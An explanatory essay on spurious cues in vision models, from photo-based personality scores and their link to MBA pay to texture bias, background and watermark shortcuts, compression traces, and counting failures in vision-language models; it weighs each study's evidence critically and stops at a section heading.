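### Personality scores from uploaded photographs

Research on personality has a better-defined label. The "Big Five" are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which psychologists usually measure with questionnaires. Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, recruited Russian-speaking volunteers online. Each answered 75 questions and uploaded photographs, and screening left 12,447 people with 31,367 pictures. One network converted each face into 128 numbers, and a second used these to predict the questionnaire scores. (The paper's listed affiliations include two companies, AIPictor and BestFitMe.)

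For 1,245 people outside the training set, the correlation between the predictions and the questionnaire scores ranged from 0.14 (openness in women) to 0.36 (conscientiousness in men). The average was 0.243, so the predictions accounted for about 6% of the variation in scores. Given two random people, the network would correctly guess which one scored higher on a trait 58% of the time. These results are much weaker than the criminality results but more credible, because high and low scorers came from the same source.

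The result still doesn't show that the network measures personality from the shape of the face. Kachur and colleagues describe taking and uploading a photograph of oneself as a complex behavioural act, and say they can't separate the effects of make-up, angle and slight expressions from those of fixed features. They asked participants for good lighting, a neutral expression, a direct look at the camera and no make-up. Conscientious people may follow such instructions more carefully, which may have given the network a cue to conscientiousness, the trait it predicted best.

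The scores also have poor discriminant validity. In the questionnaires, agreeableness and openness had a correlation of 0.23 among women and 0.20 among men. In the network's predictions, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.32. Conscientiousness and neuroticism had a correlation of −0.51 among women in the questionnaires and −0.77 in the predictions. The network was therefore partly using the same cues to predict different traits, which produced correlations unlike those in the questionnaires. Kachur and colleagues suggest that picture quality could be one such cue, though they also raise a possible biological explanation.

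### From personality scores to pay

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an updated version of this model, trained on 128,453 people, to score the LinkedIn pictures of 96,909 people who had earned an MBA at one of 110 US business schools. They called the scores the "Photo Big 5". They reprint two of Kachur and colleagues' composite faces to illustrate how a network might distinguish personality types. But Kachur and colleagues chose the faces for each composite by questionnaire score, so the composites don't show what the network used.

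The scores predicted the rank of graduates' business schools, their pay after graduation and how long they stayed in their first job. The fifth of men with the most "desirable" scores earned 8.4% more in their first job than the fifth with the least desirable, and for women the gap was 11.8%. After Guenzel and colleagues controlled for race, attractiveness, age, school and features of the photograph, the gaps were 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. In the paper's current version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026) add that people earn more when their scores match the demands of their occupation.

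"Desirable" here means whatever combination of scores goes with a better outcome. Higher extraversion scores predicted a worse school rank but higher pay. LinkedIn doesn't show salaries, so a data company, Revelio Labs, estimated them from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The study therefore shows that the photo scores predict what kind of job people get, more than how their pay compares with that of colleagues in the same job.

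The effect is small for any individual. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the averages of the top and bottom fifths are 2.8 standard deviations apart, so the 8.4% pay gap between them means about 3% more pay per standard deviation. Half of the men earned between about $89,000 and $179,000. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that the photo scores account for about 0.3% of the variation in men's pay. Guenzel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the variation remains unexplained, but they point out that employers use school rank even though it also explains little.

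They also call the 4.3% gap for men substantially larger than the 1.4% effect of attractiveness. But the 4.3% compares the top and bottom fifths, while the 1.4% is for one standard deviation of attractiveness. On the same scale, the gap for attractiveness would be about 3.9%, so the two effects are nearly equal.

### What the link with pay shows

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the MBA graduates did not take personality tests. The study therefore tests whether the photo scores predict careers, but it can't directly test whether the scores measure personality. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction, saying that predictive validity mainly concerns a measurement's usefulness rather than its meaning.

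Suppose the network responded only to how competent a face looks, and employers preferred competent-looking people. Its scores would predict pay even if competent-looking people had the same personalities as everyone else. Controlling for attractiveness wouldn't remove this effect, because a face can look competent without being attractive. Grooming and family background could have the same effect. The Scientific American piece cites a study in which people guessed others' social class correctly 57% of the time from dating-site photographs, but only 51.5% of the time from standardised ones.

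Guenzel and colleagues controlled for smiling, glasses, blur and the estimated probability of digital editing, and found similar results among photographs that were almost certainly unedited. In laboratory pictures of the same people, the scores were stable whether or not the person smiled. For 273 graduates, scores from LinkedIn pictures closely matched those from black-and-white school directory pictures taken an average of eight years earlier.

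These are good reasons to think the scores don't depend much on one day's lighting or expression. They show test–retest reliability, meaning that repeated measurements of the same person agree. But attractiveness, a competent look and a habit of dressing well for photographs can also last eight years.

The photo scores had little correlation with grades or admission test scores, so they aren't simply a measure of academic ability. Higher conscientiousness scores were associated with better schools and higher extraversion scores with worse ones, as in earlier research that used questionnaires. This is some evidence for hypothesis validity, but the comparison covers only the direction and relative size of five effects, and agreeableness had opposite effects for men and women. A better test would give the graduates a questionnaire and check whether the photo scores still predicted pay among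 people with the same answers. If they did, something other than the traits the questionnaire measured would have to explain the remaining link between photo scores and pay.

Some newer work renames what it predicts. *Knowing You at First Glance* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) predicts "apparent" personality, meaning how people perceive someone, and so avoids claiming to measure real character. Its labels are votes from a website, the Personality Database, matched to pictures from celebrity and other large face collections. The label still doesn't quite fit, because the paper is about first impressions from a face alone, and people who vote on a celebrity have probably also seen films or interviews.

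Guenzel and colleagues say their work should not be taken as support for using such scores in hiring. They note that a firm could program a system to give equal results across races and sexes and still reject one white man in favour of another because of his face. They add that people would have less reason to work on their personalities if the improvement didn't show in their photographs.

### Physiognomy and real correlations

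Andrews and colleagues place all these studies in the tradition of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the form of the body. They trace it from ancient Mesopotamia through Aristotle to Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century Italian who claimed to recognise born criminals by their faces, and describe how such theories helped justify slavery and forced sterilisation. Bowyer and colleagues say that Hashemi and Hall named Lombroso as their motivation. They also say that Lombroso's work lost credibility because it lacked valid control groups, which the mugshot study also lacked.

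Andrews and colleagues also cite earlier critics of physiognomy to support their objection to untested causal explanations, though a bad history doesn't make a finding false. They quote the Greek physician Galen, who complained that physiognomists report what they have observed but leave out the cause. They also cite Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, an eighteenth-century critic who asked why anyone should expect to read character from a face when nobody could forecast the weather two days ahead. Lichtenberg's comparison is a reason to doubt strong predictions, but a weak correlation like Kachur and colleagues' 0.243 can exist even in a very complicated system.

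The main answer to Andrews and colleagues is that a correlation can be real whatever its cause. The link between the photo scores and careers is very unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of 96,909 people, and an employer who only wanted to predict job tenure wouldn't need to know its cause. Guenzel and colleagues explicitly leave the mechanism to other researchers.

But the cause of the correlation determines where it will hold. The mugshot classifier's rule depended on the source of the pictures, so it failed on a new collection. A rule based on how people present themselves could work on LinkedIn until applicants learned which features raised their scores. Guenzel and colleagues expect that wide use would lead some people to edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery. A rule based on employers' reactions to faces could keep working as long as those reactions stayed the same,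 but its scores would reproduce employers' preferences under the label of personality. If firms used the photo scores to hire, the scores would predict careers even better, because firms would give better jobs to people with higher scores.

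## Object classifiers tested on recombined and unusual images

With visible objects such as cows and boats, researchers can either remove cues or put them in conflict. To create a conflict, they paste a water bird into a forest, or fill the outline of a boat with the surface texture of a chair, and record which cue the classifier's answer matches. These pictures are recombined images, which join cues that normally occur apart.

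An image whose cues conflict shows which cue has more weight, but not how much weight the other has. In the earlier example with two shape cues, their combined weight was 4.39 and the background's was 2.94. If both shape cues indicate "cow" and the background doesn't, the best rule still outputs "cow", but its probability for "cow" is 0.81, compared with 0.999 on a pasture. An experimenter who recorded only the outputted labels would wrongly conclude that the rule ignores backgrounds.

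### Texture against shape

In the best-known conflict test, published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to give the shape of one object the surface texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet tended to name the object that supplied the texture, while people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. The researchers concluded that convolutional networks, the older standard design that includes ResNet-50, become biased towards texture when trained on ImageNet.

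Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion and find three faults in the test. The transferred "texture" also carried colour and pieces of outline. It covered the background as well as the object, so there was more of it to detect. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have encouraged them to judge by shape.

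Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 everyday categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and converting the pictures to grey removed colour. Twenty people saw the same pictures for a fifth of a second each. For people and for each model, the table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals. CLIP, in the last row, is a model trained to match web pictures with their captions.

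| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Shuffling leaves fine texture intact, so a classifier that relied only on texture would lose little accuracy. The basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which is good evidence that texture alone was not enough for it. But the ratio between the figures doesn't measure the relative importance of shape and texture, because the two changes were not equally severe. By the researchers' measures, smoothing removed about half of the texture in a picture, while the finer shuffle removed more than four fifths of the shape. Shuffling also adds straight edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy on their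 own.

If the basic network relied mainly on local shape, it used parts of the object, which belong to the target concept, but made less use of how they fit together. Evidence from silhouettes fits this account. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that, in a study led by Biyu J. He of New York University, more than 200 networks consistently did worse than people when only an object's overall shape was available.

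Burgert and colleagues also trained the same ResNet-50 design on other kinds of images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture, and most of those trained on medical images depended more on colour. The training data therefore help determine which cue a network relies on most. Texture isn't always a proxy, because the pattern of a ploughed field is part of what "field" means in an image taken from above.

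### Birds on the wrong background

In Waterbirds, the most widely used test for background shortcuts, each picture shows a cut-out bird pasted onto a photograph of water or land. In the training set, 95% of the birds have the background that matches their label. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and *worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's accuracy on the group where it is lowest. A classifier that used only the background would be 95% accurate on pictures with the training proportions, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

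*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land. CLIP correctly classified 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% of those on water. If both kinds of bird were equally common and 95% had matching backgrounds, CLIP's average accuracy would be 93%, well above its 70.1% for waterbirds on land.

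The 18-point drop for waterbirds between water and land backgrounds is better evidence that CLIP relies on the background than the worst-group accuracy of 70.1% alone. A group may score low because its birds are harder to classify, and comparing the same kind of bird on both backgrounds largely removes this problem. CLIP still classified most waterbirds on land correctly, so it used the bird as well as the background.

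Pasting an object onto a new background can also leave unnatural edges and mismatched lighting. ImageNet-9, a test built from nine broad ImageNet categories, controls for this with two versions. One pastes each object onto a background from another picture in the same category, and the other uses a background from a random category. Both involve pasting, so the difference in accuracy measures the effect of a mismatched background. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) reports a difference of 5.2 percentage points for a ResNet-50. Backgrounds affect this network's answers but don't determine most of them.

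### Two proxies in the same picture

Photographs usually contain more than one proxy. To study this, Li and colleagues made UrbanCars, a dataset for classifying cars as urban types, such as sedans, or country types, such as trucks. They pasted each car onto an urban or country background and placed a second object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each matched the label in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so both matched in 90.25% and neither in 0.25%.

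A ResNet-50 was right 97.6% of the time on new pictures in the same proportions as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was unusual, by 11.2 points when only the second object was unusual, and by 69.2 points when both were. With both unusual, accuracy was 28.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The log-odds rule from the earlier section explains why the third drop is so much larger than the other two combined. Each proxy has a weight of 2.94. Suppose the car's own shape indicates the right label 99% of the time, which gives it a weight of 4.60. If only one proxy is unusual, the two proxies cancel out and the classifier labels the car by its shape, but if both are unusual, their combined weight of 5.89 outweighs the shape. A test that varied only the background would therefore miss the largest drop.

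Li and colleagues then tried existing methods for removing shortcuts and found that removing one often seemed to strengthen another. One method resamples the training pictures so that every combination of car type and background is equally common. It eliminated the drop in accuracy for unusual backgrounds, but the drop for unusual second objects grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points.

That comparison exaggerates how much more the network came to rely on the second object. Li and colleagues measured the drop for unusual objects on pictures with the usual background, which helped the network get the right answer until the fix made it ignore backgrounds. When both the background and the second object were unusual, the fix shrank the drop from 68.5 to 35.8 points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that changing the second object from usual to unusual lowered accuracy by 33 points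 before the fix and 38 after, averaged over both kinds of background, so the fix mostly exposed a reliance that was already there.

### The watermark on the cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many of its training pictures for "carton" carry a Chinese watermark naming a carton factory or a contact there, but none of the standard test pictures of cartons do. The researchers made ImageNet-W by adding a transparent watermark with different Chinese text to every standard test picture. With the watermark added, ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

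The rise in accuracy on cartons is stronger evidence than the fall in overall accuracy. Text across the middle of a picture hides part of the object, so accuracy could fall even if the network had never learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Many of the lost answers probably went to other categories, because ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" rose by only 7.6 points over the whole test set. But hiding part of a carton shouldn't make it easier to recognise. Larger models trained on billions of web pictures also improved on cartons. CLIP models gained 12 to 16 points, though that is only six to eight pictures out of 50. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web collection used to train several of these models.

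"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" also reports the pattern in ImageNet, though it was much weaker there than in UrbanCars. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on pictures with transferred textures made the network depend less on texture. However, the accuracy gain from adding a watermark to pictures of cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, an increase equal to three pictures. This may be because style transfer can leave a watermark intact or make it more visible.

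Their own solution trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered picture, plus a classifier that weights each layer's output. On UrbanCars, it reduced the drop in accuracy on images with two unusual proxies from 69.2 to 5.9 points. The developer has to know in advance which kinds of proxy to alter.

### Compression settings and camera data

Some proxies are practically invisible. A JPEG file's compression settings and a camera's aperture leave faint traces in the pixels, and pictures of different things often come from different equipment. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million LAION pictures that still carried camera data. Pictures with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Hashemi and Hall's withdrawn mugshot study was an extreme case of this problem, because the two groups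 of faces came in different file formats.

Stojnić and colleagues measured the association between compression settings and ImageNet categories with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The association was only 0.047 in the standard 1,000-category version and 0.067 in a larger version with about 21,000 categories. Networks trained on the larger version encoded more information about compression and relied on it more. But the two versions also differ in size and content, so this comparison can't show that the stronger association was the cause.

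In medicine, researchers run a dose-response experiment by giving groups different amounts of a drug and checking whether the effect grows with the dose. Here, the researchers varied the correlation between compression and category. They combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to make 22 compression settings, and randomly assigned one setting to each of the 1,000 categories. They then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. They trained a new network at each of several values of *p*, from 0 to 100%, using the same pictures and labels throughout.

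They measured encoding by training a linear probe to read the compression setting from the network's activity. To measure reliance, they classified each test picture by finding the training pictures that produced the most similar activity. In one condition, training pictures from the right category had the same compression setting as the test picture, and all the others had a different one. In the other, they reversed this. A network unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy measures reliance.

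Both encoding and reliance increased with *p*. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures barely changed at low values of *p* but dropped at high ones, while accuracy rose on test pictures compressed by the same scheme as the training pictures. A shortcut should produce this combination. General damage from recompression can't explain it, because every version of the training set was recompressed.

Even at *p* = 100%, the compression setting could not identify the category by itself. The 22 settings were shared among 1,000 categories, so knowing the setting narrowed the choice to about 45 and supplied roughly 4.5 of the 10 bits needed. The network had to get the rest from the objects. Yet when the researchers mapped the network's activity for two example categories, the pictures grouped by compression setting, and the two categories were almost completely mixed.

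The result shows that when compression correlates with category, a network can learn to rely on it and become less accurate, but the natural correlation in ImageNet is far below the levels that did obvious harm. The same map for a network trained on ordinary ImageNet separated the two categories well, with only slight signs of compression. In a smaller collection, the size of the problem depends on how the pictures were gathered, and it could be much larger if each category comes from a different website.

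For camera data, Stojnić and colleagues built three LAION subsets of 6.4 million pictures each, in which the correlation between camera settings and topics was 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The network trained on the most correlated subset relied most on camera data and was least accurate at recognising objects. This evidence is weaker than that from the compression experiment because the subsets contained different pictures. To strengthen the correlation, they kept only the 40 most frequent topics for each combination of camera settings, which may also have made the pictures less varied.

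### Why one fix helped with several traces

Blurring the training pictures, changing their colours and converting some to grey made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to both compression and camera data. Stojnić and colleagues also added a layer to existing models and trained it to hide the compression setting while keeping the rest of the activity as similar as possible. The layer was trained only on compression, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and camera type. They note that this contradicts the Whac-A-Mole result, in which fixing one shortcut strengthened others.

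The two results are probably compatible. Compression, resizing and camera hardware all leave traces in the fine detail of the pixels, so a network can detect them with some of the same internal features. Raising the correlation with compression alone also made networks encode more about resizing and camera make. A fix that weakens those shared features affects all the traces. A forest background and a cow beside a truck have much less in common, so a network can stop using one and continue using the other. Stojnić and colleagues measured processing and camera traces but not reliance on backgrounds or watermarks, so the networks may have shifted to visible proxies of that kind.

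Making the networks less sensitive to these traces also helped on some unusual pictures. Training on the altered pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches of ImageNet objects, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on a set of artistic and other renditions. These gains don't prove that compression caused the earlier errors, because training on blurred and grey pictures could help with sketches directly.

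### Animals in unusual places

Ordinary photographs avoid the artefacts of pasting. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a test built from photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. The researchers labelled the background of each photograph by hand, then used one CLIP model to find the backgrounds on which it identified each animal most accurately ("easy") and least accurately ("hard"). They kept 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

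That CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky and 41.8% of those in trees. Across all the animals, its accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%. Every other CLIP model in the published comparison also did worse on the hard pictures, by 9 to 25 percentage points.

Networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops, and Wang and colleagues conclude that they are more robust to these particular correlations. Some of that advantage comes from the selection, since the hard pictures are ones that a CLIP model did poorly on. Older tests on which CLIP did well have the opposite bias, because researchers selected them using the errors of ImageNet networks.

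In natural photographs, the easy and hard pictures differ in pose as well as background, since a vulture in the sky is flying and a vulture in a tree is perched. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) isolated the animal before classifying it, to test whether the background was responsible for the gap between them. For two CLIP models, the gaps stayed at about 10% and 6%, nearly the same as with the background included. Something other than the background must explain most of the gap, at least for these models.

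Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, reached a similar conclusion by blocking groups of similar image regions inside a CLIP model and measuring which ones supported its answer. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors on easy pictures and 7.3% of those on hard pictures depended mainly on the background. By this measure, backgrounds account for little more than one point of the 14.5-point gap. Most of the errors confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

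This method probably underestimates the effect of backgrounds. If a model called a polar bear on grass a brown bear, most of the evidence for "bear" would come from the animal, but the choice of species might depend on the grass. Agarwal and colleagues would count that as a confusion between similar animals. Even so, the two critiques together are strong evidence that CounterAnimal's large gaps don't directly measure reliance on backgrounds.

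### Familiar objects with an extra part

Since 2025, researchers have also used images with conflicting cues to test vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. A model asked how many legs a bird has can count them, or it can recognise a bird and answer "two". The bird's identity is a proxy for the number of legs, and it gives the right answer for nearly every photograph of a bird.

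*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) broke this correlation with altered pictures of familiar things, such as three-legged birds, five-legged dogs and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes. Five models current in early 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, they counted correctly 17% of the time on average, and only 1% of the time for birds with an extra leg. About three quarters of all their answers matched the familiar version of the object. Masking out the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models were relying partly on context, such as the shoe around the logo.

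In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures that differed in the number of one part. Sixteen newer models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models chose the familiar number, whereas an inability to count would produce a wider spread of wrong answers. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones, but each of these answers was the majority choice of 25 people, which removes most individual mistakes.

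Changing "parrot" to "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models were giving the familiar number because of the picture rather than the name. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had unusual counts. Alzahrani and colleagues ran the main test with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Switching it on for four of the models raised accuracy by 3.8 points.

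Some failures may occur simply because the model receives too little detail. In *BaseRSI* (2026), a model answered "two" in nine of ten attempts to count the legs in a picture of a three-legged rhea, a large flightless bird. Given an edited view of the same picture, it traced and counted three legs. But Vo and colleagues found that changing the size of their pictures made little difference, so low resolution can't explain every case.

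### Current models on elementary pictures

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 simple questions, more than half of which included a picture. The questions come in groups of four close variants, such as counting the mugs without steam in slightly different scenes. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average score fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each.

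Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were mistakes about position or direction (31%) and about the number of objects (23%). In only 8% of wrong answers, or less than 1% of all answers, did a model answer a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked. At least on this test, most wrong answers were therefore misperceptions that did not involve an obvious proxy.

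However, Kelly and colleagues aimed to measure reliability, and few of their questions put a familiar object in conflict with an altered detail. They also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are higher than they would be for elementary pictures in general. The best model they tested, GPT-6.2 Astra, is newer than any tested by Vo and colleagues or Alzahrani and colleagues. Its high score suggests that newer models may also do better on altered objects, but the score isn't a direct test of this.

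### Where scale and varied data have helped

Larger networks generally did better on CounterAnimal. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion LAION pictures, the drop in accuracy from easy to hard pictures shrank from 20.0 points in a small model to 10.6 in the largest. Increasing the training set from 400 million to two billion pictures reduced the small model's drop by less than one point, whereas a more carefully selected set of one billion reduced it by nearly five. A larger sample of the web repeats the correlations in a smaller one, as the theory predicts.

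Li and colleagues' results show that the benefit also depends on the proxy and on the last stage of training. The first three rows below use the same network design, and all figures are in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy lost to the watermark | Carton accuracy gained | Accuracy lost to mismatched backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 6.7 | 26 | 5.4 |
| 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then last layer on ImageNet | 7.8 | 18 | 10.4 |
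| 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, then all layers on ImageNet | 5.4 | 24 | 4.4 |
| CLIP, a larger network, with 400 million captioned pictures | 4.5 | 12 | 3.7 |

Pretraining on billions of varied pictures nearly doubled the effect of backgrounds when ImageNet training then adjusted only the last layer, but slightly reduced it when that training adjusted every layer. CLIP did best on all three measures and was also the model closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. *From What to How* (2025) likewise finds that CLIP resists spurious cues better than linear classifiers do and that larger versions do better. But it finds CLIP much worse with ambiguous names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in the picture.

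Networks also tend to share weaknesses. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured the gap in accuracy between typical and untypical pictures of each category for 89 models. The gaps across categories had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. This suggests that the pictures or the categories themselves cause much of the problem, so choosing a different network won't necessarily fix it.

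Training on data that deliberately break a correlation can help a model with that correlation but do little for others. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small vision-language models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn animals. The models' accuracy on Vo and colleagues' altered animals rose from zero to between 22% and 35%, but the gains on altered logos, flags and other objects were smaller and less consistent. In CounterCount, larger models in most families did better on altered pictures. But Anthropic's Sonnet 5, which had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures (96.9%), scored only 47.5% on altered ones, below two models with freely downloadable weights.

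### Damaged pictures and untested proxies

Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories against 20 different backgrounds. CLIP's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs, with drops ranging from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others. It's hard to know how much of the drop came from the new backgrounds and how much from damage to the objects during editing without also testing edited images that keep a typical background.

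*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) passes the ordinary pictures through the same image generator as the altered ones, which is a suitable control. But generators can also be biased toward familiar versions of objects. The researchers rejected 426 of the 936 altered pictures that the generator produced, and for counting tasks they rejected almost two thirds. Some of these were ambiguous or poor in quality. The remaining pictures may overrepresent changes that are easy for a generator to draw.

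Generated images can also contain hidden proxies. Stojnić and colleagues trained a network on generated images of ImageNet categories, all saved with the same high-quality compression. The network still relied on faint traces of compression and resizing about as much as one trained on real photographs. Generators may therefore copy the traces that accompany each kind of object in their training data.

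Worst-group accuracy also can't reveal a proxy that nobody has noticed, because it requires a label for the proxy on every test picture. Researchers had used ImageNet for about a decade before Li and colleagues reported the watermark on its carton pictures. Searching the network's features can uncover some of these proxies. *From What to How* automatically flagged features that contributed unexpectedly to CLIP's confident answers, and the researchers then inspected them by hand and found more than 220 failures. This works when a person can recognise the feature from example pictures, which is easy for a watermark but not for a faint trace of JPEG compression.

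## Images edited or generated to show what a category contains

Recombined images test only cues that researchers already suspect. To look for others, researchers can edit or generate images that show what a model's category contains. They can adjust an image until a classifier's score is as high as possible, edit a single attribute of a face and see how the score changes, or ask a vision-language model to draw the category. Each method adds something to the classifier or its label, such as a rule about what natural images look like, an image generator or a written request, and this addition can introduce its own proxies.

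### Adjusting the picture instead of the weights

Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation holds the weights fixed and adjusts the picture. It usually starts from random noise and repeats the step

*x* ← *x* + *η*∇*s*(*x*),

where *x* is the list of pixel values, *s*(*x*) is the score for the category, ∇*s*(*x*) is the slope of the score with respect to each pixel value, and *η* is a small step size.

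On its own, this rule tends to produce noise with a very high score, because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square has 150,528 values. Suppose they run from 0 to 1 and the score has a slope of 0.01, up or down, for each. Shifting every value by 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the score by about 15, though a person would barely see the difference. The usual remedy is a penalty *R*(*x*) that is large for unnatural pictures, with a weight *λ*:

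*x* ← *x* + *η*∇[*s*(*x*) − *λR*(*x*)].

*SALVE* (2025), a method for finding and controlling a network's internal features, penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. It also randomly shifts, scales and rotates the picture between steps, so a pattern remains only if it still works after small movements.

The best-known result is from *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015). They started from noise and altered the image to maximise a network's score for "dumbbell", while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but with muscular arms attached. The researchers suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

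The arms must have come from the classifier, because a rule about neighbouring pixels contains no information about arms. This is good evidence that an arm raises the dumbbell score, but not that the classifier needs one. If a dumbbell adds 2 to the score and an arm adds 0.5, maximising the score will produce both, even though a dumbbell alone would get 80% of the combined score. Mordvintsev and colleagues did not report how the network scored photographs of dumbbells alone, which would have shown whether it needed the arm.

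### When a generator supplies the arms

Simple penalties still leave the pictures looking strange, so newer methods use generators trained on photographs. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the goal as sampling pictures with probability

*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)·exp(*βs*(*x*))/*Z*,

where *p*(*x*) is the picture's probability among natural images, *β* sets how much the score counts, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. With *β* = 0, the samples are ordinary pictures. As *β* grows, high-scoring pictures dominate. Zhou and colleagues prove that, for any given average score, this formula stays as close as possible to the natural distribution, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

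But generated images that stay close to natural ones also keep their correlations. Suppose 80% of natural dumbbell pictures include an arm, or odds of 4 to 1. With everything else in the picture equal, the formula multiplies these odds by exp(*β* × the score an arm adds). If the classifier ignores arms, the factor is 1 and 80% of the generated dumbbells still have arms. If an arm adds 1 to the score and *β* = 1, the odds become 10.9 to 1, or 92%. An arm in one of these pictures is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on arms. The rise from 80% to 92% shows the classifier's effect, and measuring it requires a comparison with pictures generated without the classifier.

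*DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce pictures that strongly activate a classifier's features. Its tests covered 30 ImageNet categories, 15 of them chosen because an earlier project had marked all five of their top features as spurious. Zhou and colleagues object that searching through text limits what the method can find. Everyday language has a word for an arm but not for the faint traces of JPEG compression that some networks rely on.

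### Adding lipstick to a face

Maximisation can produce a dumbbell and an arm together without showing how much each contributes. To measure one cue's effect, an experimenter has to change that cue alone. *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) does this for faces with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one generates pictures and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so that the first improves. The generating network, *G*, turns a list of 128 numbers, *z*, into a face, and similar lists give similar faces.

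To find the change in *z* that adds lipstick, Denton and colleagues estimated *z* for CelebA photographs with and without lipstick and fitted a linear boundary between the two groups. The lipstick direction, *d*, is perpendicular to this boundary. They then gave a smile classifier the faces *G*(*z*) and *G*(*z* + *d*) and counted how often its answer changed. The table gives the percentage of faces first classified as smiling that changed to not smiling, and the percentage of those first classified as not smiling that changed to smiling.

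| Edit | Changed to "smiling" | Changed to "not smiling" |
|---|---|---|
| Lipstick added | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| Heavy make-up added | 12.4% | 1.6% |
| Beard removed | 11.8% | 0.8% |
| Goatee added | 0.9% | 12.4% |
| Stubble added | 2.2% | 11.8% |
| Face made younger | 2.6% | 7.0% |

In the generated faces, lipstick and make-up make the classifier more likely to answer "smiling", and facial hair makes it less likely to. Its errors on real photographs show the same pattern for lipstick. It wrongly reported a smile for 17.5% of unsmiling people with lipstick and 12.1% of those without, and it missed 4.2% of the smiles with lipstick and 11.3% of those without. People who wear lipstick differ from others in many ways, so the real photographs can't isolate its effect, but they show that the pattern isn't limited to generated faces.

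### The editor has correlations too

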